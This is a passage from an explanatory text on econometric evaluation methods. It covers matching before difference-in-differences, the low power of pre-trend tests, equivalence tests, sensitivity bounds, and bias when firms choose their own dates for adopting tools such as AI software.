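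In Liu and Vazquez-Bare's simulation with 1,000 units, the true effect is 5 for every unit in every period, and the single regression on the matched data overstates it by 0.70, or 14 per cent. To fix this, they compare each cohort separately with its own matches and then average the results. Chetty and colleagues' regression does nearly the same, because it has separate year constants for each grant year. De Silva and colleagues report one set of year constants for all their matched pairs, so their estimate may contain some of this bias.

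### How precise a matched estimate is

Matching usually discards most of the comparison units, which can make the estimate less precise. Ge and Ham (2025), in *Bias-Variance Tradeoff of Matching Prior to Difference-in-Differences*, therefore recommend judging a method by its mean squared error, the squared bias plus the variance. If an unmatched estimate has a bias of 1 and a standard error of 1, its mean squared error is 2. If matching removes all the bias but doubles the standard error, the mean squared error rises to 4.

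They find that matching on fixed characteristics usually reduces bias, but the loss of precision can outweigh that gain. Matching on past outcomes as well gives a lower variance than matching on fixed characteristics alone, because it doesn't shrink the matched sample any further. In their re-examination of a study of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer platform that began paying some contributors, matching on both characteristics and past activity had the lowest mean squared error. The unmatched estimate was biased towards zero, so managers who relied on it might have missed a real benefit.

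The standard error is often wrong after matching. Most researchers take it from the final regression, which treats the matched sample as if it were the original data. Liu and Vazquez-Bare show that this standard error can be too large or too small.

The usual standard error is too large when the effect is the same for everyone. Untreated areas with different characteristics grow at different rates, and the regression includes these differences in the noise even though matching has already accounted for them. In one simulation, the usual standard error was 0.257 and the true one was 0.086, so real effects would often go undetected.

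The usual standard error can be too small when the effect is largest in the areas that would otherwise have grown least. The larger effects then partly offset the lower growth, so treated areas seem to change by more similar amounts than they would if the effect were constant. In a second simulation, the usual standard error was 0.209 and the true one 0.239, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals covered the true effect only 91 per cent of the time. A formula that accounts for the matching step gave the right coverage in both simulations. Clustering by project, as in the HOPE VI study, accounts for projects that appear more than once but doesn't correct this error.

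Liu and Vazquez-Bare also tested the methods on a US job-training programme from the 1970s, where a randomised experiment provides a benchmark. They compared trainees with people from a national survey, matched on age, education, marital status and ethnicity, but not on past earnings:

| Method | Estimated effect on yearly earnings | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised experiment | $886 | $488 |
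| Unmatched regression | $1,714 | $486 |
| Matched, usual standard error | $930 | $593 |
| Matched, corrected standard error | $930 | $635 |
| Matched sample, each match counted once | $418 | $522 |

The matched estimate is much closer to the experimental result than the unmatched one, but its 95 per cent interval runs from −$316 to $2,175, so it doesn't rule out the unmatched figure either. The last row comes from dropping the unmatched people and running an ordinary regression without weighting each remaining person by how often they served as a match. Someone who is the closest match for ten trainees has to count ten times, and leaving out these weights cut the estimate by more than half.

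## Testing for different trends before treatment

Most evaluators, whether or not they use matching, test whether outcomes in treated and comparison units followed the same trend before treatment. Liu and Zhao reported a p-value of 0.241 for London cafés, and Tagawa reported 0.308 for health centres. Neither result was significant, so both studies passed. How reassuring this is depends on how large a difference in trends the tests could have missed.

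### The joint test

The test uses the event-study coefficients from before treatment, measured from event time −1. If parallel trends and no anticipation hold throughout, their true values are all zero. Write $\hat\theta$ for the list of $K$ estimated coefficients and $\hat\Sigma$ for their estimated variances and covariances. The joint test computes

$$W = \hat\theta'\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,\hat\theta$$

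and fails the study if $W$ exceeds the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom. $W$ is large when the coefficients are far from zero relative to their standard errors. It also allows for the fact that the coefficients share a base period and therefore tend to err in the same direction.

Suppose an event study of home sales gives coefficients of −2 at event time −3 and −1 at event time −2, each with a standard error of 1. The treated areas seem to have been gaining one sale per 1,000 homes a year on the comparison areas. If the noise is equally large in each year and unrelated between years, the correlation between the two estimates is 0.5, and

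$$W = \frac{(-2)^2 - (-2)(-1) + (-1)^2}{0.75} = 4$$

The cut-off for two coefficients is 5.99, so the study passes the test, with a p-value of 0.135. But if the drift continued at the same rate, it would add 1 to the estimated effect in the first year, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. The average would be 2, compared with an estimated effect of only 3 for rebuilding in the first example.

Whether the study passes also depends on the rule for judging the coefficients. Many researchers check each coefficient separately, and this study fails that check because −2 is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The sup-t test compares the largest absolute ratio of coefficient to standard error with a stricter cut-off that allows for the number of coefficients. Here the cut-off is about 2.21, so the study passes again.

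The data fit a drift of 2 sales a year exactly as well as no drift, because the estimates of −2 and −1 are as far from −4 and −2, the values that drift would produce, as they are from zero. The joint test's p-value of 0.135 is not the probability that the trends are parallel, and the test would detect a true drift of 1 sale a year in only about 42 per cent of samples.

### How large a drift published studies could miss

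Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, measured this problem in published research. Roth searched three leading economics journals from 2014 to June 2018 and found 70 papers with an event-study plot. The data needed to replicate the plot were unavailable for 43 of them, and further exclusions left 12. Only one of the 12 reported a joint test, and none discussed how large a pre-trend its data could rule out. Roth therefore used the most common formal rule, which counts a study as passing if no single coefficient before treatment is significant.

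For each study, Roth did the following:

1. Keep the original number of periods and the estimated variances and covariances of the coefficients.
2. Suppose that treated units gain a fixed amount on comparison units in every period, before and after treatment.
3. Find the drift that the test would detect half the time, and the larger drift that it would detect 80 per cent of the time.
4. Calculate how much each drift biases the estimated effect and how often the 95 per cent confidence interval misses the true effect, first for all samples and then only for samples that pass the test.

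The table gives the median of Roth's 12 results for the average effect after treatment, with the range in brackets:

| Drift | Intervals that miss the true effect, all samples | Intervals that miss it, samples that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 4% (1–5%) |
| Detected half the time | 45% (9–76%) | 43% (9–87%) |
| Detected 80% of the time | 80% (14–98%) | 82% (25–100%) |

A difference in trends that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time, which researchers usually regard as adequate power, caused a bias similar in size to the study's estimated effect in many cases, and larger in some.

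If a study has one coefficient before treatment and one after, with equal standard errors, and the treatment has no effect, a steady difference in trends moves the two true coefficients away from zero by the same amount in opposite directions. They are therefore equally likely to be significant. If the test before treatment detects the difference in trends half the time, the analyst will also find a false effect half the time, rather than the intended 5 per cent. The problem gets worse with each further period after treatment because the bias accumulates.

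More periods before treatment make a steady drift easier to detect, but they help less with other kinds of drift. An accelerating drift, for example, is small before treatment, when the test could detect it, and large afterwards. Early periods can also be irrelevant. Roth gives the example of a study of COVID-19 cases, where trends before 2019 would be of little use.

Twelve papers are a small sample, and all of them had passed peer review. If journals prefer studies without significant pre-trends, published studies will tend to have weak tests. The figures may therefore understate the power of tests in evaluations generally.

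### Why the bias can be larger in studies that pass

Roth also finds that the studies that pass the test are not a random sample, and that the bias among them is usually larger than it would be if nobody had tested.

In *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?*, an early version of the paper, Roth (2018) traces this to noise in the base period. Suppose the drift is 2 sales a year, treatment has no effect, and the study estimates one coefficient before treatment and one after, each with a standard error of 1. The true coefficients are −2 and +2. The study passes if the first estimate is between −1.96 and 1.96, which happens slightly less than half the time, when noise has pushed the estimate towards zero. If the gap between the groups in the base year is 1 too low by chance, both estimates are 1 too high, because both subtract that gap. The pre-trend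 then looks flatter and the estimated effect is further from the truth.

With one coefficient on each side, the average estimate among studies that pass is

$$E[\hat\beta_{post} \mid \text{pass}] = \tau + \delta + \frac{Cov(\hat\beta_{pre}, \hat\beta_{post})}{Var(\hat\beta_{pre})}\left(E[\hat\beta_{pre} \mid \text{pass}] - \beta_{pre}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the true effect, $\delta$ is the bias from the drift, and $\beta_{pre}$ is the true coefficient before treatment. In the example, the ratio is 0.5 and the first coefficient averages about −1.18 among studies that pass the test. The average estimate among those studies is therefore 0 + 2 + 0.5 × 0.82 ≈ 2.4, compared with 2 across all studies.

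Roth proves that the bias always grows in this way if the coefficients have equal variances and equal positive correlations, and the drift always runs in the same direction. Real data don't meet these conditions exactly. In the 12 studies, with the drift that the test detects half the time, selection raised the bias in the average effect by a median of about 12 per cent and a maximum of 48 per cent, and the bias in the first-period effect by a median of 51 per cent and a maximum of 103 per cent. Selection reduced the bias in two studies for the average effect and in three for the first period.

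A journal that publishes only studies that pass the test can still reduce the average bias of what it publishes, because it also rejects many bad designs. Suppose half of all studies have a drift that the test detects half the time, the others have parallel trends and pass 95 per cent of the time, and passing raises the bias of a drifting study by 20 per cent. The share of drifting studies then falls from 50 per cent to 34 per cent among published ones, and the average bias falls by about 17 per cent. If 90 per cent of studies have the drift, the share falls only to 83 per cent and the average bias rises by about 10 per cent, so the rule works worst for designs that were already doubtful.

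### Larger samples and false effects

Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, simulated studies of the size common in research on information systems, including software rollouts. With 1,000 units, the joint test detects a drift of 0.05 standard deviations a period in 63 per cent of samples. If that drift continued for five periods after treatment, it would bias the average effect, measured from the last period before treatment, by 0.15 standard deviations. By Ghose Chowdhury's guide to typical effects, that is as large as the effect of changing a website's recommendations. Neighbourhood evaluations usually have far fewer than 1,000 treated units, such as 14 Promise Zones or about 200 HOPE VI projects.

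Ghose Chowdhury also simulated a drift of 0.10 standard deviations a period with a treatment that has no effect. The analyst wrongly finds an effect in 71.7 per cent of all samples and in 24.9 per cent of those that pass the test. The test removes most of the false findings here, but the error rate among samples that pass is still about five times the nominal 5 per cent. A sample passes when noise happens to hide the drift in the early periods, but the drift continues after treatment and biases the estimate.

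In most of Roth's studies, by contrast, passing the test made the confidence intervals miss the true effect more often. By Roth's formula, whether passing makes such misses more or less common depends on how the noise in the pre-treatment coefficients is related to the noise in the estimated effect. Ghose Chowdhury advises reporting the estimate with a sensitivity analysis, whatever the result of the test.

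### When a passed test does no harm

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille defend the test in *Is Inference Conditional on Not Rejecting a Pre-test Less Reliable than Unconditional Inference?* (2024, revised 2026). They prove that if the conditions being tested hold, confidence intervals remain valid among studies that pass. In large samples, a 95 per cent interval from these studies covers the true effect at least 95 per cent of the time, and typically more often.

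Let $A$ be the event that the estimate is close enough to the true effect for the interval to cover it, and $B$ the event that the pre-treatment coefficients are close enough to zero to pass. If the estimates are jointly normal and parallel trends hold, the errors behind both events are centred on zero. A theorem called the Gaussian correlation inequality then gives

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \geq P(A)\,P(B), \quad \text{so} \quad P(A \mid B) \geq P(A)$$

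The theorem holds however strongly the estimates are correlated, and it covers the joint test, the sup-t test and all the newer estimators for staggered adoption. In the first row of the table from Roth's study, where there is no drift, intervals from samples that pass the test miss the true effect at most 5 per cent of the time, which is consistent with the theorem.

The guarantee applies only when the trends are parallel, and the analyst doesn't know whether they are. The 2026 revision also gives conditions under which intervals cover the true effect more often after a passed test, even though the trends differ.

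An earlier version, *Under the null of valid specification, pre-tests cannot make post-test inference liberal* (2024), finds less cause for concern in Roth's simulations than Roth does. Selection raised the bias by more than 20 per cent in only two of the 12 studies, and the test stopped the analyst from using a biased estimate half the time. The count of two is for the average effect over all periods after treatment. For the effect in the first period, the count is nine, so evaluators who report early results have more reason to worry.

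Borusyak and colleagues designed their test to avoid the selection problem. The analyst fits area and period constants to untreated observations only, adds an indicator for each of the last few periods before treatment, and tests whether the indicators' coefficients are all zero. The analyst then drops the indicators and estimates the effects separately by imputation.

If the untreated outcomes have equal variance and are uncorrelated over time, the imputation estimate is unrelated to the test result, so selecting studies that pass the test doesn't distort it. This is because imputation is then the most precise linear unbiased method. The true values of the test coefficients are zero under parallel trends, so if the imputation error were correlated with those coefficients, subtracting a multiple of them from the estimate would make it more precise without adding bias, which is impossible.

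However, a drift can bias imputation more even before any test, because imputation measures from the average of all earlier periods. In the three-period example from the first section, that baseline gave a bias of 1.5, compared with 1 when measuring from the last period alone. Among samples that pass the test, the bias from using the last period alone rises above 1, but in this example it stays below 1.5. The independence also fails when good years tend to follow good years, as they often do in home sales.

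### Equivalence tests

The usual test assumes that the trends are parallel unless there is evidence against it, so it is easier to pass with a small or noisy dataset. An equivalence test assumes that the difference in trends is too large unless the analyst can show otherwise.

Bilinski and Hatfield (2018), in *Nothing to See Here?*, reviewed all 51 difference-in-differences papers published in two leading medical journals from 2018 to 2022. In 27 of them, the authors plotted the outcomes and judged by eye that the trends looked parallel. In 18, they tested for a difference in slope and treated a p-value above 0.05 as proof that there was none. Bilinski and Hatfield propose a different procedure:

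1. Choose the largest change in the estimated effect, $\delta$, that would not matter in practice.
2. Estimate the effect with the ordinary model, which assumes parallel trends, and call the result $\hat\beta$.
3. Estimate it again with a model that allows a different trend, and call the result $\hat\beta^{(e)}$. The simplest version gives treated units their own linear trend.
4. Test the hypothesis that $\beta - \beta^{(e)}$ is at least $\delta$ in size. The trends pass only if the data reject this hypothesis.

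This puts the threshold on the scale of the treatment effect, which is easier to judge than a difference in slopes. With $T$ periods in total and a linear trend, the two estimates differ by $T/2$ times the estimated difference in slope.

Suppose an evaluator has ten years of data and estimates that sales grew by 0.1 a year more in treated areas than in the others, with a standard error of 0.1. The ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.32, so the study passes. The two estimates of the effect differ by 0.5, with a standard error of 0.5. At the 5 per cent level, the equivalence test requires 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5 = 1.32 to be below $\delta$. If the evaluator decided beforehand that a change of 1 sale would matter, $\delta$ is 1 and the study fails. With four times as many areas and the same estimate, the standard error halves, the total falls to 0.91, and the study passes. More data make the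 equivalence test easier to pass if the difference is small, but make the ordinary test harder to pass because it then detects even trivial differences.

Dette and Schumann reverse the null and alternative hypotheses in the same way for the separate pre-treatment coefficients of an event study, so the analyst can test whether departures from parallel trends are small without assuming that they follow a straight line.

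An evaluator with few units may fail the test even when the trends are parallel. Bilinski and Hatfield show that the test has good power if the threshold is an effect that the study could reliably detect. They also show that screening studies this way adds no bias under several common patterns of noise, and little under some others. The model that allows different trends has to be correct, and the evaluator has to defend both that model and the choice of $\delta$.

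Analysts also can't use a passed equivalence test to determine how wide the confidence interval for the effect should be. Roth and colleagues point out that these methods give no formal guarantee about that interval, which is what most readers want to know.

### Conditional extrapolation

Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, connect the test to the interval. They assume that if departures from parallel trends before treatment are below a threshold $M$, departures after treatment are no more severe than those before. If the earlier departures are above $M$, they set no limit on the later ones. They call this the conditional extrapolation assumption, and in their view researchers implicitly make it when they run a pre-trend test.

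The procedure measures departures from one period to the next. Suppose the event-study coefficients at event times −4, −3, −2 and −1 are 0.1, 0.4, −0.1 and 0. The steps between them are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1. The analyst then does the following:

1. Choose how to measure severity, for example by the largest step (0.5) or the average size of a step (0.3), and choose the threshold $M$.
2. Stop without reporting an interval if the estimated severity is at or above $M$.
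3. Otherwise, report an interval around the usual estimate:

$$\hat\tau \pm \left(\kappa\,\hat{S}_{pre} + \frac{f}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here $\hat{S}_{pre}$ is the estimated severity and $n$ is the sample size. The factor $\kappa$ turns severity into the largest possible bias, and $f$ allows for sampling error in both the estimate and the severity. With one period after treatment, $\kappa$ is 1. With four periods and severity measured by the largest step, departures accumulate to at most 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, so $\kappa$ is their average, 2.5. If the severity is 0.5, the average effect over four periods could be wrong by up to 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, before allowing for sampling error.

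Mikhaeil and Harshaw apply the method to a pilot programme in Vietnam, where the central government abolished elected district councils in selected provinces in 2009. They set the threshold at half of the outcome. Provinces with and without councils had followed almost the same trend in the existence of educational and cultural programmes, and slightly different trends in the use of tap water. Both outcomes pass the test, and their confidence intervals are wider than the conventional ones and include zero. The trends in the presence of agricultural support centres differed so much that this outcome fails the test, and Mikhaeil and Harshaw report no estimate for it.

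In their simulations with 100 observations per group and period, when the true departures were below the threshold, these intervals covered the true effect at the intended rate among samples that passed the test, but conventional intervals did not. When the true departures were above the threshold and a sample passed by chance, neither kind of interval was reliable.

The evaluator has to justify the threshold $M$ and the measure of severity, and either choice can change the result. In an illustration with US crime rates, Mikhaeil and Harshaw compared Virginia, which had made it easier to carry guns, with Maryland. When they averaged the year-to-year departures and set $M$ at a fifth of the average outcome, assault rates passed the test. When they used the largest gap relative to a single base year, the rates failed even with $M$ at half the average outcome.

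The guarantee also requires the true severity to be clearly above or below $M$, because no test can reliably classify a borderline case. So far the method covers only programmes in which all treated units start on the same date. Mikhaeil and Harshaw leave staggered adoption to future work, so a city that rebuilds estates over several years could apply the method to only one cohort at a time.

### Bounds on the effect

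In *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, Rambachan and Roth (2023) replace the pass-or-fail test of earlier trends with a sensitivity analysis. The analyst states how large departures from parallel trends could be after treatment, relative to those before it, and reports the range of effects consistent with that assumption. Chiu and colleagues used this method in their reanalysis of political science studies.

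Take the same coefficients, whose largest step is 0.5, and suppose the first estimate after treatment is 1.2. If the next step in the untreated trend is no larger than 0.5 in either direction, the true effect lies between 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7. Write $\bar{M}$ for the largest later step as a multiple of the largest earlier one. The range is then

$$1.2 \pm 0.5\,\bar{M}$$

It reaches zero when $\bar{M}$ = 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4, the breakdown value. An effect of zero or less would therefore require a departure at least 2.4 times as large as the largest seen before treatment.

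Later effects are less secure because departures can accumulate. The table continues the example with invented estimates for the following periods:

| Event time | Estimate | Range if later steps are no larger than 0.5 | Breakdown value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 to 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.3 to 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −0.2 to 3.8 | 0.9 |

The estimated effect grows, but the evidence that it is positive weakens each period. By event time 3, the whole estimate could come from a departure from parallel trends of the size seen before treatment, repeated each period in the same direction.

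If the earlier data show a steady drift, it fits better to assume, as Rambachan and Roth also allow, that the slope of the drift changes by no more than a set amount from one period to the next. Suppose the treated units had gained 0.5 in every earlier period. If the drift continues unchanged, the effect at event time 0 is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. If the slope can change by up to 0.1, the effect lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The choice between the two restrictions depends on what the analyst thinks caused the earlier differences, such as a few one-off shocks or a long decline.

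These calculations treat 1.2 and 0.5 as exact, but both are estimates. Suppose each has a standard error of 0.3. The true value of the first could then plausibly be as low as about 0.61, which would lower the breakdown value from 2.4 to about 1.2 even if the 0.5 were exact. The 0.5 is also probably too high, because it is the largest of three noisy estimates. Even if the trends were exactly parallel, the largest of the three estimated steps would average about 0.4.

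The full method accounts for both errors:

1. Take a candidate value for the effect, for example zero.
2. Among all the departures that the restriction allows, find those that, together with this effect, fit the estimated coefficients best. The fit takes account of the variances and covariances of the coefficients.
3. Reject the candidate if even the best fit is further from the estimates than noise can explain.
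4. Repeat for other values. Those that remain form the confidence interval.

The analyst doesn't know which earlier step was truly the largest, so the method computes an interval for each possibility and combines the intervals. If the pre-treatment data are noisy, the combined interval will be wide even when the trends are parallel.

The method also assumes that earlier departures from parallel trends are informative about later ones, which fails if a new shock coincides with adoption. If the analyst matched on outcomes in the earlier periods, the steps in those periods are artificially small, which makes the range too narrow. The steps must also come from coefficients that share a single base period. Some software packages don't use a single base period by default, which produces a kink in their plots.

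### What to report

An evaluator can combine these methods in three steps.

1. **Calculate the power of the test.** Choose the smallest drift that would change the conclusion, then calculate how often the test would detect it. Roth's R package, `pretrends`, does this for steady drifts and for other shapes the user supplies. In the home sales example with two coefficients, the report would state that a drift of 1 sale a year would bias the average effect over three years by 2, and that the test would miss it 58 per cent of the time.
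2. **Show the plot.** Include every estimated coefficient before treatment, with one base period and simultaneous confidence bands. Give the p-value of the joint test, but report the estimated effect whatever the p-value is. An evaluator who uses an equivalence test or conditional extrapolation should choose the threshold before seeing the results and explain it.
3. **Report the bounds.** Give the confidence interval for later departures half as large as the earlier maximum, equally large and twice as large, along with the breakdown value. Do this for each event time that matters to the decision, because the first year can be secure when the fourth is not.

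How reassuring a breakdown value is depends on local events before and after treatment. A value of 2.4 is reassuring if the earlier years included a recession and a factory closure, and nothing as disruptive was expected after treatment. It is much less reassuring if the earlier years were calm and a new rail station opened near the rebuilt estates in the year they were finished.

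## When units choose their own treatment date

If a rail station happens to open in the year new homes are ready, the coincidence biases the estimate of the homes' effect. When units choose their own treatment dates, such overlaps are often not coincidental, because an event that changes a unit's prospects may also be its reason for adopting the treatment. Treatment timing is endogenous when it depends on a unit's own past, present or expected outcomes. Most firms decide for themselves when to start using an AI tool, so an evaluator has to know which reasons for choosing a date don't bias the estimate.

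### Three reasons for adopting a useless tool

Suppose that an AI tool has no effect on a firm's monthly orders, and that orders at firms without it never change. The table gives the gap in orders between adopters and non-adopters at each event time, for three different reasons for adopting:

| Reason for adopting | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Estimate, measured from −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
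| The firms are permanently better | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| They have just had one unusually good month | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| They win a lasting contract and adopt the tool that month | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | +2 |

Adoption by permanently better firms does not bias the estimate. The gap of 2 is there both before and after adoption, so the subtraction removes it and gives the correct estimate of 0.

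When firms adopt a tool after an unusually good month, their orders return to normal just as they start using it, so a tool with no effect appears to reduce orders by 2 a month. The event-study plot shows signs of this, because the points at event times −3 and −2 are both −2. An evaluator who noticed that the base month was unusual could measure from event time −2 instead and get an estimate of 0.

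The plot is flat until adoption, then jumps to 2 and stays there, exactly as it would if the tool worked. No pre-trend test can detect the contract's effect, because the gap was zero in every earlier month. Rambachan and Roth's bounds don't help either, because the largest step before adoption is 0, so the range is 2 ± 0 whatever multiple of that step the evaluator allows. The conditional extrapolation assumption of Mikhaeil and Harshaw is also false here, because a large departure from parallel trends follows a flat pre-trend.

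If the firms instead win the contract one month before they adopt the tool, the gaps are 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2. Measured from event time −1, the estimate is 0, which is correct, but the plot shows the same points of −2 as it did for the good month. A pre-trend test would therefore reject this design, even though it gives the right answer, and accept the one in which the contract and the tool arrive together. Moving the base to −2, which corrected the estimate for the good month, would here produce a false effect of 2. The gaps for the good month and the early contract are identical until adoption, so the evaluator can tell the two cases apart only by finding out whether the extra orders were going to last.

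With yearly data, the evaluator usually can't tell whether the contract came in the month of adoption or the month before, because both months usually fall in the same year. When they do, the estimate includes the contract either way.

The pre-trend test can also miss a temporary high that covers all the data from before adoption. If the records begin only two months before adoption and both were good months, the gaps are 2, 2 and then 0, so the pre-trend is flat and the estimate is −2. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods* (2024) proves a more general result for outcomes that depend on their own past values. If the adoption decision gives equal weight to each earlier outcome, the pre-trend can be exactly zero even though parallel trends fails. *Back to Feedback* (2025) finds many such cases, with substantial bias, in a model with only three periods.

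### What the decision depends on

Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, give the condition that separates harmless reasons from harmful ones. Let $\omega$ stand for everything about a unit that its decision depends on, apart from pure chance. Parallel trends holds for every possible decision rule based on $\omega$ if and only if

$$E[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0) \mid \omega] = E[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0)]$$

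Under this condition, someone who knew $\omega$, everything behind a unit's decision, still couldn't predict whether its untreated outcome was about to change by more or less than average. If the condition fails, at least one decision rule based on $\omega$ breaks parallel trends. Parallel trends might still hold under another rule, but only because that rule happens to fit the way the outcome moves. The evaluator therefore has to know what units acted on, but not how they weighed it. With staggered dates, the condition has to hold between each period and the next.

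The condition becomes easier to judge with the usual model of the untreated outcome, $Y_{it}(0) = \mu_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{it}$, in which $\varepsilon_{it}$ is a shock specific to the unit:

| What the decision depends on | What parallel trends then requires | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent traits | Units with different traits have the same expected change | $E[\varepsilon_2 \mid \mu] = E[\varepsilon_1 \mid \mu]$ |
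| Permanent traits and past shocks | Past shocks neither fade nor grow, on average | $E[\varepsilon_2 \mid \mu, \varepsilon_1] = \varepsilon_1$ |
| The unit's own gain $\tau$ and cost $\kappa$ | Units with large gains would not have changed differently without treatment | $E[\varepsilon_2 \mid \tau, \kappa] = E[\varepsilon_1 \mid \tau, \kappa]$ |
| Anything, including future shocks | Every unit's untreated outcome changes by the same amount | $\varepsilon_2 = \varepsilon_1$ |

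An evaluator who is unwilling to rule out any reason for adopting has to make the assumption in the last row. It is usually false, and the comparison units' data can show this, because the assumption would require all their outcomes to rise and fall by the same amounts.

The second row shows why the good month and the early contract give different answers. Both sets of firms acted on a past shock, but the contract lasted and the good month did not. The condition holds if the outcome follows a random walk, in which the best forecast of next month's shock is this month's. *When should pre-trends be parallel?* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2026) shows that, in that case, pre-trends are parallel for every rule based on past information only if units had no shocks of their own before treatment. If firms react to past shocks, a failed pre-trend test is therefore weak evidence against the design.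 The test is most informative when firms act only on permanent traits, because the same condition then makes trends parallel before and after treatment. Even this assumes that outcomes behave the same way throughout the study.

Marx, Tamer and Tang (2023), in *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices*, start from decision-makers who plan ahead and learn over time. Let $U$ be what a unit knows at the outset. They assume that this initial knowledge doesn't predict the untreated change:

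$$E[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0) \mid U] = \text{constant}$$

When nobody has started treatment in period 1, parallel trends then holds if the outcome in that period tells the unit nothing new about its prospects, either with or without treatment:

$$E[Y_2(d) \mid U, Y_1(0)] = E[Y_2(d) \mid U] \quad \text{for } d = 0, 1$$

Parallel trends can still hold when a firm plans ahead, whether it adopts early to find out if a tool works or waits because the decision is hard to reverse. Neither choice uses outcomes that the firm has yet to see. Parallel trends can fail when a firm looks at its recent results, revises its view of how it would do without the tool, and uses that to decide when to adopt.

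Marx and colleagues' simplest example is a training programme that enrols everyone who is out of work and nobody else. Without the programme, employment could only have risen or stayed the same among the people enrolled, and could only have fallen or stayed the same among everyone else. The two groups' trends would therefore have been parallel only if nobody's employment had changed. Marx and colleagues took the idea from a 1978 study in which Ashenfelter found that trainees' earnings had typically fallen in the year before training.

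### How large the bias can be

Ghanem and colleagues also derive a formula for the bias. Let $\rho$ be the share of a unit's deviation from the average that carries over to the next period, and $\zeta$ the new shock that arrives in that period. Then

$$\text{bias} = (\rho - 1)\big(E[Y_1 \mid D=1] - E[Y_1 \mid D=0]\big) + \big(E[\zeta_2 \mid D=1] - E[\zeta_2 \mid D=0]\big)$$

The first term is the gap before treatment multiplied by the share of it that would have disappeared, with the sign reversed. The second is the difference in new shocks between the two groups. In the orders example, permanently better firms have a gap of 2 and $\rho = 1$, so the bias is 0. Firms that adopt after one good month also have a gap of 2, but $\rho = 0$, so the bias is −2. Firms that win the contract as they adopt have no earlier gap, so the whole bias of 2 comes from the new shock.

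Ghanem and colleagues tried the formula on a different sample from the 1970s US job-training programme that Liu and Vazquez-Bare used. The randomised experiment showed a gain of $1,794 a year in this sample. Difference-in-differences with a comparison group from outside the experiment gives $3,621, which is $1,827 too high. The pre-trend difference was $198 with a standard error of $280, so the pre-trend test did not detect this bias.

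Before the programme, trainees earned $12,119 less than the comparison group. Two estimates put the share of an earnings gap that lasts from 1975 to 1978 at 0.603 and 0.695. With these values, the first term of the formula gives a bias of about $4,800 or $3,700. The second term is unknown, but if it equals its pre-programme counterpart, −$2,049, the total bias falls to about $2,800 or $1,600. All four calculations get the direction of the bias right, but its size is uncertain. One reason may be that the formula uses a single $\rho$, although real earnings gaps mix permanent and temporary differences.

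Adjusting for age, education, marital status and ethnicity halves the earnings gap and reduces the bias to $642. If gaps tend to close, a larger gap before treatment means a larger bias, which is another reason to match on fixed characteristics.

The Medicaid data are less worrying here. The states that expanded had 53.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 adults before expansion, but nearly all of a mortality gap persists from one year to the next. Adjusting for county characteristics cuts the initial gap to 3.5. Governors could still have acted on mortality shocks they saw coming, but Ghanem and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, since weather and outbreaks are hard to foresee even a year ahead. A firm usually knows much more about next year's sales than a governor knows about next year's deaths.

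An evaluator who knows only the direction of selection can still put limits on the effect. Marx and colleagues assume that, without treatment, adopters would have ended up with lower outcomes than non-adopters but would have grown faster. The true effect then lies between the simple gap between the two groups after treatment and the difference-in-differences estimate. In the job-training data, this range runs from −$8,498 to $3,621, which contains the true effect but is too wide to be very useful. If firms adopt after a good month, both assumptions reverse. The range in the orders example is then −2 to 0, which also contains the true effect.

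### Why firms adopt AI

The same reasoning applies to the usual reasons for adopting an AI tool.

**Expected gains.** Suppose a tool raises a firm's orders by a tenth, and its monthly licence costs as much as the firm earns from 3 orders. A firm with 20 orders a month would gain 2, so it doesn't buy the tool. Then a new client brings it to 40 orders, the gain rises to 4, and the firm buys the tool that month. Its orders go from 20 to 44 after a flat pre-trend, and the estimate is 24 although the true effect is 4. If the gain instead depends on the kind of work a firm does, which rarely changes, the firm may buy when the price falls far enough. Parallel trends can still hold in that case, as long as firms that do this kind of work would have grown at the same rate as others without the tool.

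**Learning from earlier adopters.** Marx and colleagues leave out learning between units, but their distinction between kinds of news still helps. A firm that waits until others have shown that a tool is safe is acting on news about the tool. If firms differ only in how cautious they are, this needn't affect their untreated trends. A firm that adopts because a competitor's new tool is taking its customers is acting on news about its own prospects without the tool. If it permanently loses 2 orders a month and adopts in the month the loss begins, the estimated effect for that firm is too low by 2 orders a month. A firm losing customers this way is also a poor comparison for the competitor until it adopts, because its lost orders are a spillover.

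Firms also buy software when they have spare cash. If the cash came from an unusually good year, the estimate is too low, as it was after the good month. If it came from selling a building, the purchase date depends on a past event unrelated to orders, and parallel trends can hold. But a firm with money to spend may also hire staff or open an office in the same year, and the estimate will include the effects of those decisions.

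**Expected growth** is the hardest of these reasons to deal with. A firm that adopts to prepare for growth has a flat pre-trend, and its later growth is then mistaken for an effect of adoption, as with the contract.

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how deeply large US companies used AI, based on the companies' annual filings for 2016 to 2025. Companies with higher scores tended to have a higher Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the value of its assets. Yu and colleagues warn that firms with higher growth potential or stronger fundamentals may be more likely to adopt AI. For revenue per employee, they raise the opposite possibility, that firms outside the technology sector may find AI more attractive if their staff are less productive. They make no causal claims.

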